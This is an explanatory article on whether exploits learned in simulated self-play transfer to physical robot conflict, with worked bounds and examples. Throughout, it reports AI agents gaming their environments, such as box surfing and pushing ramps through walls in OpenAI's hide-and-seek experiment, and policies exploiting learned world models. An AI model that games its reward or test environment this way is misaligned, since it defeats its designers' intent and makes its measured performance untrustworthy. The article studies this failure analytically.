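# Whether exploits learned in simulated self-play transfer to physical conflict

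## Self-play, simulators and three kinds of exploit

Self-play trains a program for a contest by having it compete against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Programs trained this way have beaten leading human players at Go and the video game Dota 2. Researchers have since turned to machines that move and collide. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, is about drones that hunt an evasive target with a net. Training takes place mostly in a simulator, a computer model of the machines and their surroundings, where programs often find ways to win that nobody planned. Some of these depend on mistakes in the simulator and would fail on a real machine. Some are sound tactics, and some work only against the opponents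 met in training. Telling these three kinds apart before a real fight is difficult, and it starts with understanding how the training works.

### Policies, rewards and opponents

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For a robot the observations might be camera images and joint angles, and the actions motor commands. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the standard goal, which in slightly simplified notation is

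$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ picks, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a fight, the reward can simply be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of how the win came about.

Self-play supplies the learner's opponent, usually by freezing one side's policy while the other side adapts to it, then swapping the roles. Because the opponent improves along with the learner, the difficulty stays about right without a human to set it. A known weakness is that a policy that plays only its latest self can win with a narrow set of moves and forget how to beat anything else. OpenAI's Dota 2 program therefore played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones,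 according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). League play adds more varied opponents, which can include agents trained by other methods. *TStarBot-X* (2020) traces the idea to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which kept a growing league of diverse agents playing one another.

In theory, self-play moves towards an equilibrium, where neither side in a two-sided contest can gain by changing its strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it on average. But self-play against sampled past versions only approximates an equilibrium, and an opponent can exploit whatever gap remains.

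### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator stores a state, chiefly the position and velocity of every body, and moves it forward in small time steps. The documentation for MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the experiment below, sets out the equation that the engine has to solve. In MuJoCo's *Computation* it reads

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

where $\dot{v}$ is the acceleration, $M$ the inertia, $c$ the effect of gravity and rotation, and $\tau$ the forces from motors and other outside pushes. The last term holds the forces that arise when bodies touch (and from other constraints, such as joint limits), translated into the coordinates of the joints. At each step the engine works out where everything is and what is touching what. A routine called the contact solver finds $f$, the engine solves the equation for the acceleration, and then it steps the velocities and positions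 forward.

Finding $f$ is the hard part. Exact solutions for rigid bodies with friction can take a lot of computation, so engines approximate. MuJoCo uses soft contacts, which let bodies sink slightly into each other before the model pushes them apart. Real materials also give under pressure, so softness is not in itself a mistake. Time steps also introduce error. With a step of 0.002 seconds, for example, an object moving at 10 metres per second travels 2 centimetres between checks.

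Other simulation errors don't involve contact. Aljalbout and colleagues list robot frames that bend under load while the simulated ones stay rigid, and batteries whose voltage drops during hard acceleration, so that the motors deliver less torque than in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026) divides faults in simulated dynamics into wrong parameters, such as an incorrect friction value, and missing mechanisms, such as a battery that was never modeled.

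Engineers accept these faults because simulation is safe and cheap, and modern software can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time. The case for simulation is even stronger for fighting robots, because a policy early in training loses nearly every bout, and each loss on hardware may mean a repair.

The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and on real hardware. If $J_s(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in simulation and $J_r(\pi)$ the same quantity in reality, the gap is $|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|$. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments themselves. The distinction is useful because, as they point out, a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, and a policy can transfer well if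 it is robust to the mismatch. Zero-shot transfer, the strictest test, means running the policy on hardware with no training beyond the simulator. Engineers prepare for it in two main ways. System identification means measuring the real machine and fitting the simulator to the measurements. Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy cannot rely on one setting. Even so, a policy may meet situations unlike any it trained on, which researchers call out of distribution.

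### Two senses of "exploit"

People who work on learning agents use the word "exploit" for two different things, and arguments about transfer go wrong when they run together.

In one kind of exploit, the agent takes advantage of the simulator to get its reward in a way the designers did not intend and would have prevented had they seen it. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, but admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

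The other sense of exploit, from game theory, is taking advantage of the opponent. A player who notices that an opponent favours rock can leave the equilibrium strategy and play paper more often, which wins more against that opponent but risks losing to somebody else. The same collection includes an example from a more complex game. Diplodocus, a Meta AI program for a version of the board game Diplomacy, often opened as Germany with a strong navy, which left its western border weak against France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalls that most French players had a chance to attack but didn't take it, because they did not regard a naval Germany as a threat. The opening worked because of what people playing France tend to believe, not because of a fault in the game software.

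Winning behaviours learned in simulated self-play fall into three kinds. A simulator artefact depends on an error or omission in the simulator, so its advantage vanishes on a real machine. A transferable tactic keeps its advantage in the physical world. An opponent-specific exploit wins only because of a habit or weakness of particular opponents, so it may fail against others even if it is physically realistic.

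OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* gives a clear example of that last problem. Simulated humanoids trained by self-play at sumo wrestling and other contests learned to tackle, duck and fake with little more than a reward for winning. But pairs of agents that learned together also developed policies tailored to each other, which failed against new opponents with different characteristics. The remedy was to train each agent against several opponents, some older versions and some from parallel training runs.

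These kinds of exploit can overlap. For example, a feint may fool only one opponent, and only because the simulator lets the feinting robot recover its balance too easily.

### The hide-and-seek experiment

The best-known demonstration of unplanned strategies in simulated physics is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), run at OpenAI in the MuJoCo engine. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them in place so that only their own team could unlock them. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, seekers received the reverse, and neither team was directly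 rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

Six strategies followed, each a response to the one before. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together into forts and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a fort and jump in. Within a further 10 million, the hiders were hauling the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The team expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games in all, seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the fort, which the researchers named box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box as well, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

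Nobody would try this with real robots because it takes too many games. With the default settings, reaching the fourth strategy alone took 132 million games and 34 hours of computing. At one minute a game, a single physical arena would need about 250 years to play that many. About 4,000 games ran in parallel throughout, as Benson reported in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*.

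Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the movement rule allowed this even when they were off the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could push itself along and take the box with it. On a real floor a rider cannot do this, because the box pushes back on the rider with equal force. Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but the original account attributes it to the movement rule that the designers wrote, which seems the better diagnosis. A more accurate contact solver would not have prevented box surfing.

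Other behaviours did exploit the physics. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Quanta Magazine described the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it did not always stop ramps. The solver's soft, step-by-step contact forces may have been too weak at that angle to push the ramp back, though the published accounts say only that the hiders abused the contact physics. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward, according to OpenAI captions reproduced by Packt Hub, a technology news site.

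The simplest trick appeared in the earliest versions, where the floor had no edge. Hiders picked up something to hide behind and ran away for ever. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders carried a wall and always won, but in the captions the object is a box and the behaviour is described as rare. The designers prevented this with walls around the play area and a penalty of −10 for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the game, the penalty also applied to carrying an object outside, which would remove the advantage of pushing ramps through walls. The designers left box surfing in and reported it as one of the six stages.

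The table sorts these behaviours into the three kinds. The classification is inferred from how each behaviour works, since the experiment did not test any of them on hardware.

| Behaviour | What it depends on | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Building forts | Solid objects that block sight and movement | Transferable tactic |
| Climbing in by ramp | A slope that the agent can move and climb | Transferable tactic |
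| Locking ramps far away | An instant lock that opponents cannot undo | Transferable tactic, given a real lock as good |
| Box surfing | A force on the agent with no ground to push against | Simulator artefact |
| Locking boxes that no fort needs | Opponents who surf | Opponent-specific exploit |
| Pushing ramps through walls | Contact forces that fail at certain angles | Simulator artefact |
| Launching upward off a ramp | Either contact errors or ordinary momentum | Unclear |
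| Running away for ever | A floor without end | Simulator artefact, though retreat behind cover is sound |

Locking the spare boxes is a sensible defence against box surfing, but it wastes time against an opponent who cannot surf, which on real ground should be everyone. One side's artefact can therefore teach the other side habits that have no use outside the simulator, even though no single habit looks like a glitch. Whether a behaviour counts as an artefact also depends on the machine as well as the simulator. Box surfing is an artefact for machines that push against the ground, but a robot with a propeller gets its thrust from the air and might well ride a box across a floor.

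The rules of a simulated contest, like its physics, can produce tactics that don't transfer to real conflict. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build large forts around it. Instead, during the opening phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in. Real robots could do the same in a physical arena with that rule. The tactic would not work in a conflict, where nobody agrees to stand still.

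### What evidence exists

Hide-and-seek shows how readily unplanned strategies arise, and OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that agents quite often find unintended uses for an environment or its physics engine. The project provides no evidence about whether such strategies transfer to hardware. The researchers ran what they called transfer tests, in which agents with hide-and-seek experience learned five new tasks and did better than the comparison agents on three. But all five tasks took place in the same simulated world, with the same objects and actions.

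Direct evidence about war would be the combat record of a policy known to come from self-play, with enough detail about its training to tell whether a tactic was sound or just happened to suit the opponents it met. Armed forces have obvious reasons to keep both the record and the training details secret. The practical substitutes are robot contests and test flights, which put learned policies on real hardware, often against an opponent that resists. We can learn much about physics from them but less about opponents, because a contest has rules and a finishing time, and a rival has far less reason than an enemy to look for a policy's weak points.

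## How self-play finds the simulator's errors

A learning algorithm can find a fault in a simulator without intending to cheat, because a shove that wins through good balance earns the same reward as one that wins because the physics engine miscalculated a collision. If the second kind of shove wins more often, the algorithm reinforces it more.

Random variation and selection are enough to exploit a simulator's faults, without any plan to deceive. Lehman and colleagues (2020) collected stories of this from evolutionary computation, where a program makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. Dharna and colleagues present their 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, as a sequel covering other branches of machine learning. The two collections show that very different algorithms exploit faults, but not how often, because people don't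 submit stories about training runs where nothing odd happened.

### The simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give the effect a precise form. Suppose an engineer doesn't know a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, but can say how probable different values are. Call one full set of values a world, $\xi$, and let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected total reward in that world of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The engineer wants the policy with the highest average over all possible worlds, $J(\theta)$. Training can only use a sample of $n$ worlds, so it maximises

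$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

The simulation optimisation bias is the amount by which the best score in the sample exceeds, on average, the best score that any policy truly has:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \;\geq\; 0$$

The average winning score is never lower than the true value of the best policy, $\theta^*$. Because $\theta^*$ is a candidate in every sample, the winning score is always at least as high as the score of $\theta^*$. Over many samples, the score of $\theta^*$ averages to its true value, so the average winning score is at least that high, and it is higher unless $\theta^*$ comes top in every sample. This upward bias arises even when errors are as likely to lower a policy's score as to raise it, because taking the maximum tends to select policies whose scores the errors raised.

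The bias falls or stays level as $n$ grows. With three sampled worlds, a policy's average score equals the average of its scores on the three possible pairs of worlds. A single policy used for all three pairs cannot do better, on average, than three policies that are each the best for one pair. So the expected winning score is no higher with three worlds than with two, and the same argument applies to any $n$ and $n+1$. The true best score does not depend on $n$, so the bias cannot rise either.

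Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person about to be shot out of a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person adjusts the spring to keep the flight low without knowing which planet it is. With 30 sampled worlds, the bias was about 0.9 metres of height, and it fell steadily as the sample grew. They also ran policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that has to centre a ball and a cart that has to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulated world solved both tasks in that world, but on the hardware they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. These failures fit the theory but don't prove that the policies were exploiting an error, since a policy can also fail because it is fragile in conditions it wasn't trained on.

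The proof holds only if reality comes from the same distribution as the simulated worlds. If every simulated world shares an omission, sampling more of them does not help. Domain randomisation has the same limit. Varying friction and mass in hide-and-seek, for example, would not have removed box surfing, because the movement rule that allowed it would have been the same in every world.

### The best of a million strategies

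A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every strategy available to a fighting robot truly wins 50% of its bouts, but the simulator's estimates of these win rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A search tries a number of strategies and keeps the one with the highest simulated win rate. The second column below gives the average of this highest win rate. The next two columns give the same figure when each strategy is scored by its average win rate over 25 simulated worlds, first with errors that are independent between worlds, then with half of the error variance common to all of them.

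| Strategies tried | One world | 25 worlds, independent errors | 25 worlds, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 53% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 55% | 68% |

All of these strategies win half their bouts on a real machine. Running more bouts in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the error is systematic, and a strategy with an error of +20 points would still win 70% of its bouts there.

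For a large number of strategies $N$, the excess grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. More search therefore increases the excess, but slowly. Going from a thousand strategies to a million adds 8 points. Halving $\sigma$ halves the excess, so making the simulator more accurate helps more than shortening the search.

Strategies in a real contest also differ in quality. If true win rates vary as much as the simulator's errors do, again with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 1,000 strategies appears to win 73% of the time but truly wins about 61%, so half of its apparent advantage is real. Selection of this kind will tend to find strategies that are partly good and partly lucky in their simulator, and their simulated scores don't show how much is due to each.

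Real training differs from the example in ways that mostly make exploitation easier. It changes a policy a little at a time in whatever direction raises the reward, rather than drawing strategies at random. Once a policy reaches the edge of a region where the simulator is wrong, each small step further in may raise the reward again. Errors are also more uneven than a normal distribution would predict. Most strategies in hide-and-seek gained nothing from the contact physics, while pushing a ramp through a wall at the right angle gained a great deal. However, similar strategies have similar errors, so a million policies from one training run amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts.

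### Where the errors sit

Simulators are least accurate when modelling contact. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) had a real robot arm repeat the same movements 20 times while 24 cameras tracked it to within a millimetre, then ran those movements in three popular simulators. They concluded that simulators could accurately model the control and geometry of an arm, but that interactions with objects remained unsolved. Even when the arm had nothing to touch, one physics engine became unstable when a single joint moved, apparently because parts of the simulated arm were colliding with each other. The paper tested 2018 versions with mostly default settings, so its rankings are out of date, but contact is still difficult to simulate. A fight consists largely of contact, so the moments that earn the most reward in a simulated bout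 tend to be the ones the simulator models least reliably.

The time step also causes errors when something moves fast. An engine that checks for contact only at the end of each step could let the tip of a spinning weapon pass straight through thin armour. Stepping can also create energy. Explicit Euler, the simplest method of advancing a simulation, multiplies the energy of a frictionless spring by $1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$ at each step, where $\omega$ is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. For a spring that bounces five times a second, with a step of 0.002 seconds, the energy grows about sevenfold in one second. Robotics engines generally use better methods for this reason. With a poor method, a robot with springy legs could learn to gain energy by bouncing on the spot before every charge.

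Simulated motors are often better than real ones. Collins and colleagues list torque variations that the model leaves out, as well as gear backlash, the small free play between gear teeth when a motor reverses. A policy trained with ideal motors can learn to reverse direction many times a second, which might let it dodge very well in the simulator but make a real gearbox rattle.

A simulator that leaves out the delay between a command and the joint's movement lets a policy react faster than any real machine can. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) analysed a recording of a walking robot whose joint angles lagged the commands by about 80 milliseconds. An opponent's arm swinging at 10 metres per second travels 80 centimetres in that time. Without the delay, a simulated policy can wait for a blow to start and still avoid it.

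A simulator may also leave out battery drain, motor heating and structural damage. A simulated robot without these limits can attack its opponent continuously, and a reward for winning will encourage it to do so. Endurance and damage matter more in combat than in tasks such as walking or grasping, where an engineer might consider each omission harmless.

Errors can also make the simulated robot worse than the real one. If the simulator wrongly makes a sound tactic fail, training drops the tactic, and nobody can tell from the finished policy that anything is missing. Training keeps tactics that benefit from errors in the policy's favour, so those errors still show in its behaviour. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore and colleagues, describes a common case between these two. Friction is hard to model, and simulations often underestimate it, so the resulting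 policy may send motor commands too weak to move the real robot.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some simulators use a neural network, often called a world model, instead of hand-written physics. The network learns from recordings to predict what happens next, and the policy trains inside its predictions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) reported an early case of exploitation. Their agent practised dodging fireballs in a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom and learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

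A learned simulator has errors in situations that its recordings barely cover, and the policy chooses which situations it enters. Singh tested this with a published world model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. He trained policies inside many versions of the model and then ran them in a conventional physics simulation. Every version that he trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in the conventional simulation. The policies may have fallen because the 200-second recording used to train these versions contains no falls, and inside the model a fall happens only when the network predicts one.

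Better predictions did not solve the problem. Singh further trained 18 copies of the published model on data from his physics simulation. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the less accurate original produced policies that made the robot walk. Singh worked alone with one robot, one gait and a physics model he had built by hand, and never used hardware, so the numbers may not apply to other systems. Still, accuracy on recorded motion can be a poor guide to accuracy in the situations an optimiser reaches.

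*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also argues against judging simulators by their average error in predicting one step ahead. It proposes training the simulator in a zero-sum game against a policy that searches for errors it can exploit. It also claims that a reinforcement learning algorithm will "inevitably" exploit the tiniest inaccuracies. That seems too strong, since the original ANYmal D model was imperfect and still produced policies that walked. A policy can learn to exploit an error only if doing so raises its reward and the search can find it.

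### What an opponent adds

A robot learning to walk alone can ignore most of its simulator's faults once it has a good gait. In self-play, when one side starts winning bouts by using an error, the other side's reward falls until it either uses the error too or learns to counter it. Either response puts both policies in more situations where the error matters, which gives them more practice there and more chances to find related errors. In hide-and-seek, for instance, the hiders ended up locking every box to stop the seekers from box surfing.

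The drift is easier to see in a small constructed game, where each side can fight soundly, use a glitch, or adopt a counter that stops the glitch but is otherwise a little clumsy. The table gives the row strategy's win rate in the simulator.

| | Against sound | Against glitch | Against counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Glitch | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Counter | 40% | 70% | 50% |

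Until someone finds the counter, the glitch is the better choice whether the opponent fights soundly or also uses the glitch, so both sides end up using it all the time. Once the counter is available, the equilibrium strategy is to fight soundly 40% of the time, use the glitch 20% and play the counter 40%. No opponent in the simulator can beat this mixture on average. But 60% of the time, the mixture is either using or countering an error that doesn't exist on real machines. Suppose that on hardware the glitch fails and wins only 30% of bouts against a sound fighter, while the counter still wins 40%. The mixture then wins only 42% of bouts against an opponent that always fights soundly.

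Self-play also hides the inflated score that would otherwise warn engineers of an exploit. When both sides have the same policy, each side's win rate averages 50%, whether they use sound tactics or both exploit the contact solver. Matches against older versions might reveal a sudden jump in win rate, but a sound new tactic also produces one.

Competition can also make a policy rely less on the simulator's errors. A good counter removes much of the advantage of a glitch, as the locked boxes did, and an opponent that keeps changing its tactics forces a policy to cope with more varied situations than a fixed task would. Whether competition increases or reduces this reliance overall probably depends on the contest and on how easy the errors are to counter. The idea that self-play drifts towards situations the simulator models badly is an inference from how self-play works, supported by episodes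 like box surfing. To measure this drift, researchers would need to train the same machine in the same simulator with and without an opponent, then compare how much each policy relied on the simulator's errors.

### How many errors a search turns up

Deliberate searches give some idea of how many errors simulators contain. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) used fuzzing, which tests software with many automatically varied inputs, on four physics engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Nimble from Stanford. They ran each engine on two scenarios, one with bouncing balls and one with something more specialised such as a robot arm, with 10,000 starting states per scenario. Errors occurred on 5,932 of the 80,000 inputs, or about 7%.

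An error here meant a violation of one of two rules. The forward rule is that two clearly different starting states should not lead to nearly identical final states under the same forces. This holds only without friction, which can bring a fast box and a slow box to rest in the same place, so the tests left out friction, one of the hardest things to simulate. The backward rule applies to gradients, which some engines compute to show how a small change at the start would alter the result. After the starting state is changed slightly, repeatedly correcting it along the gradient should restore the original final state, and the gradient is wrong if it doesn't.

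Gradient errors outnumbered the others in most scenarios, which limits what the total shows about exploits. A wrong gradient misleads a learner that uses the engine's gradients, but many reinforcement learning algorithms only observe what happens in the simulation. The total also counts inputs, not separate faults. With help from the developers, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven underlying bugs by the time of writing, and they flagged 341 inputs as possible false alarms.

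Some of the traced bugs would matter in a fight. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each impulse twice, which doubled the total momentum. A robot trained in that engine could have learned to strike while its opponent was touching something else. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, and a user had independently complained that this spoiled an agent's training. Both bugs were found in versions from 2023 or earlier.

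The fuzzer also found more errors when it used earlier results to favour starting states far from those that had produced no errors. It found at least 13% more than with random choice in every scenario, and 195% more in the best case. Reinforcement learning has a stronger guide, since reward leads it directly to the errors that increase it.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, searched for simulator errors in a way closer to how a policy finds them. They had AI coding agents build 25 robot simulations of tasks such as welding, pouring wine and folding laundry. A separate AI agent then tried to break each one using only actions the robot was allowed to take. A simulation had a defect if some sequence of these actions made it unstable, for example by producing infinite values, or led to a physically impossible state, such as an object flying away. The agent found a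 real defect in about three quarters of the simulations. In a football simulation, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed with no further contact from the robot. In a cooking simulation, lowering a bowl past the edge of the counter left the sauce floating in the air.

The coding agents repaired these defects and checked the repairs by replaying the sequences that had triggered the defects. The three-quarters figure applies to new simulations written by AI, several with purpose-built physics, and an engine that has been in use for years might do better. The figure is also a share of simulations with at least one fault, while PHYFU's 7% is a share of inputs, so the two can't be compared. The audit looked only for breakdowns and impossible states, so it would miss a floor with slightly too much grip, even though that error might decide a shoving match.

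Faults that look absurd are easy to recognise. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 500 video clips of physics failures in games and found that 40% involved gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, while only 13% involved collision detection. The clips came largely from players who had noticed something strange and shared it, so the proportions reflect which faults people notice. A learning algorithm can also exploit faults that people don't notice. An extra 2% of grip, which nobody watching the bout would see, earns reward just as a flying ball does.

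## What decides whether a strategy survives outside the simulator

An extra 2% of grip in the simulator matters only if it changes who wins, which can be measured with a payoff table from game theory. Each row is a complete way of attacking, each column is a complete way of defending, and each cell gives the attacker's win rate. Bouts in the simulator produce one table, and bouts between real machines would produce another. A strategy survives the move to hardware if the win rates it relies on are similar in both.

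Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, define a simulation-based game as one whose payoffs come from running a simulator instead of from a formula. They assume that the simulator is right on average, so enough runs would reveal the true payoffs. This assumption suits the auctions in their experiments, whose rules a program can reproduce exactly, but not a robot fight, where the simulator may be wrong however often it runs. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in their survey of the field, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, warn that the simulator may only approximate the game of interest.

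### The 2e bound

Suppose the attacker's simulated win rate differs from the real one by at most $e$ for every pair of attack and defence. If both sides play an equilibrium of the simulated game, neither could raise its real win rate by more than $2e$ by changing its strategy alone. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved this in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* for payoffs estimated from a limited number of games, but the proof works for any source of error.

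Let $(a^*, d^*)$ be an equilibrium of the simulated game and $a$ any other attack. Then

$$u(a,d^*) \;\leq\; \hat{u}(a,d^*) + e \;\leq\; \hat{u}(a^*,d^*) + e \;\leq\; u(a^*,d^*) + 2e$$

The first and last steps switch between real and simulated win rates, each introducing an error of at most $e$. The middle step holds because no attack does better than $a^*$ against $d^*$ in the simulator. The same argument applies to the defender. It also applies to strategies that choose at random between several options. The win rate of such a strategy is a weighted average of cells, so its error is also at most $e$.

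The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose two attacks each win 55% of simulated bouts against the only defence, but win 50% and 60% of physical bouts. An attacker relying on the simulator has no reason to prefer the better attack. Choosing the worse one means winning 10 percentage points less often, which is twice the simulator's error of 5 points.

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bound also works in the other direction, so every real equilibrium is within $2e$ of an equilibrium in the simulator. An engineer who keeps only the exact simulated equilibrium may discard the real one. Keeping everything within $2e$ is sure to include the real one, but also includes strategies that may be up to $4e$ off in reality.

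All of this is useful only if $e$ is small, and showing that on hardware takes many fights. Tuyls and colleagues applied their method to versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, using between 63 and 133 games for each pairing. They had at least 78% confidence that $e$ was below 0.15, a bound that still allows a player to gain up to 30 points by switching strategies. For a table of two attacks and two defences, the same method needs about 1,000 bouts per cell, or 4,000 in total, to find all four win rates to within 5 points with 95% confidence. A simulator can easily run that many, but they would measure only its own win rates. Measuring the gap between the simulator and reality would take about 4,000 real fights.

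More simulation removes false equilibria that arise by chance. In an auction experiment by Wellman and colleagues, chance made many strategies look like equilibria after 100 samples per cell, but these steadily disappeared as the number of samples per cell rose to 1,000.

The bound is a worst case, and real losses can be far smaller. In another of their auction examples, with payoffs spread over a range of 28, the theory guaranteed only that $e$ was below about 5.6, but a player could gain just 0.01 by leaving the equilibrium estimated from the samples. However, the errors there were random noise, and each player had only two strategies. In a search through a vast number of policies, the simulation optimisation bias pushes the result towards the worst case.

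### How small errors grow during a fight

The error $e$ in a win rate builds up from errors at individual time steps. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how large it can get. To apply it to a fight, hold both sides' policies fixed, so that the bout becomes a single random process. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference between simulated and real reward at any step. For the physics, take the probabilities of all possible next states in the simulator and in reality, and add up the absolute differences. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest value of this sum from any starting state. If $V$ is the expected total reward in reality and $\hat{V}$ the same in the simulator, the lemma states that

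$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the task, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to about 100 steps. For an engagement of exactly $H$ steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the equivalent

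$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\leq\; \epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T \frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

Errors in the reward add up over the steps, but errors in the physics grow with the square of the engagement's length because a mistake at one step can affect the reward at every later step. Each step misplaces at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability, and this share can lose at most one unit of reward for each remaining step. The remaining steps add up to $H(H-1)/2$ over the engagement, and multiplying this by $\epsilon_T/2$ gives the second term.

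This counts some of the probability more than once, since a simulated bout that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.04$, the original lemma allows an error of 198 when the highest possible total reward is 100. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two worlds still share. After $t$ steps, the shared part is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which gives

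$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

or about 66 in the same example. They also construct a pair of tiny worlds whose values differ by exactly this amount, so no better bound exists that uses only these quantities. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* takes this as a reason to change how simulators learn, since more careful analysis of the gap cannot help.

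A fight usually has a single result at the end. If the final state records who won, the shared probability gives a simpler limit, and the real and simulated win rates can differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon_T/2)^H$. The table below applies this limit to a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, in a simulator that misplaces one thousandth of the probability at each step.

| Length of engagement | Steps | Largest possible gap in win rate |
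|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 5 points |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 39 points |
| 1 minute | 3,000 | 95 points |

A gap of at most 5 points over a three-minute bout is guaranteed only if the simulator assigns no more than about six millionths of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step.

A real gap would reach these limits only if every departure from the simulation changed the result and the robot could never recover. Some events in a fight, such as losing a wheel, have that effect, but most do not, because the robot can correct small errors, such as a slight slip, at the next step.

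The lemma also has a weakness when applied to physical machines. If the simulator predicts an exact position and the machine ends up a micrometre away, $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, just as it would if the machine were a metre away. For smooth motion, the distance between the simulated and real states is a more useful measure. Suppose each step multiplies the existing distance by at most $L$ and adds at most 1 millimetre. After $H$ steps the distance is at most $1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}$ millimetres. With $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds 1 centimetre, however long the fight lasts, but with $L = 1.1$ it can pass a metre within 50 steps.

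A robot that keeps correcting its balance behaves like the case with $L$ below 1. A glancing collision can behave like the case with $L$ above 1, because a small change in angle sends the robot off in a different direction. A long engagement made up of movements the robot can correct may therefore transfer better than a short one decided by a single collision.

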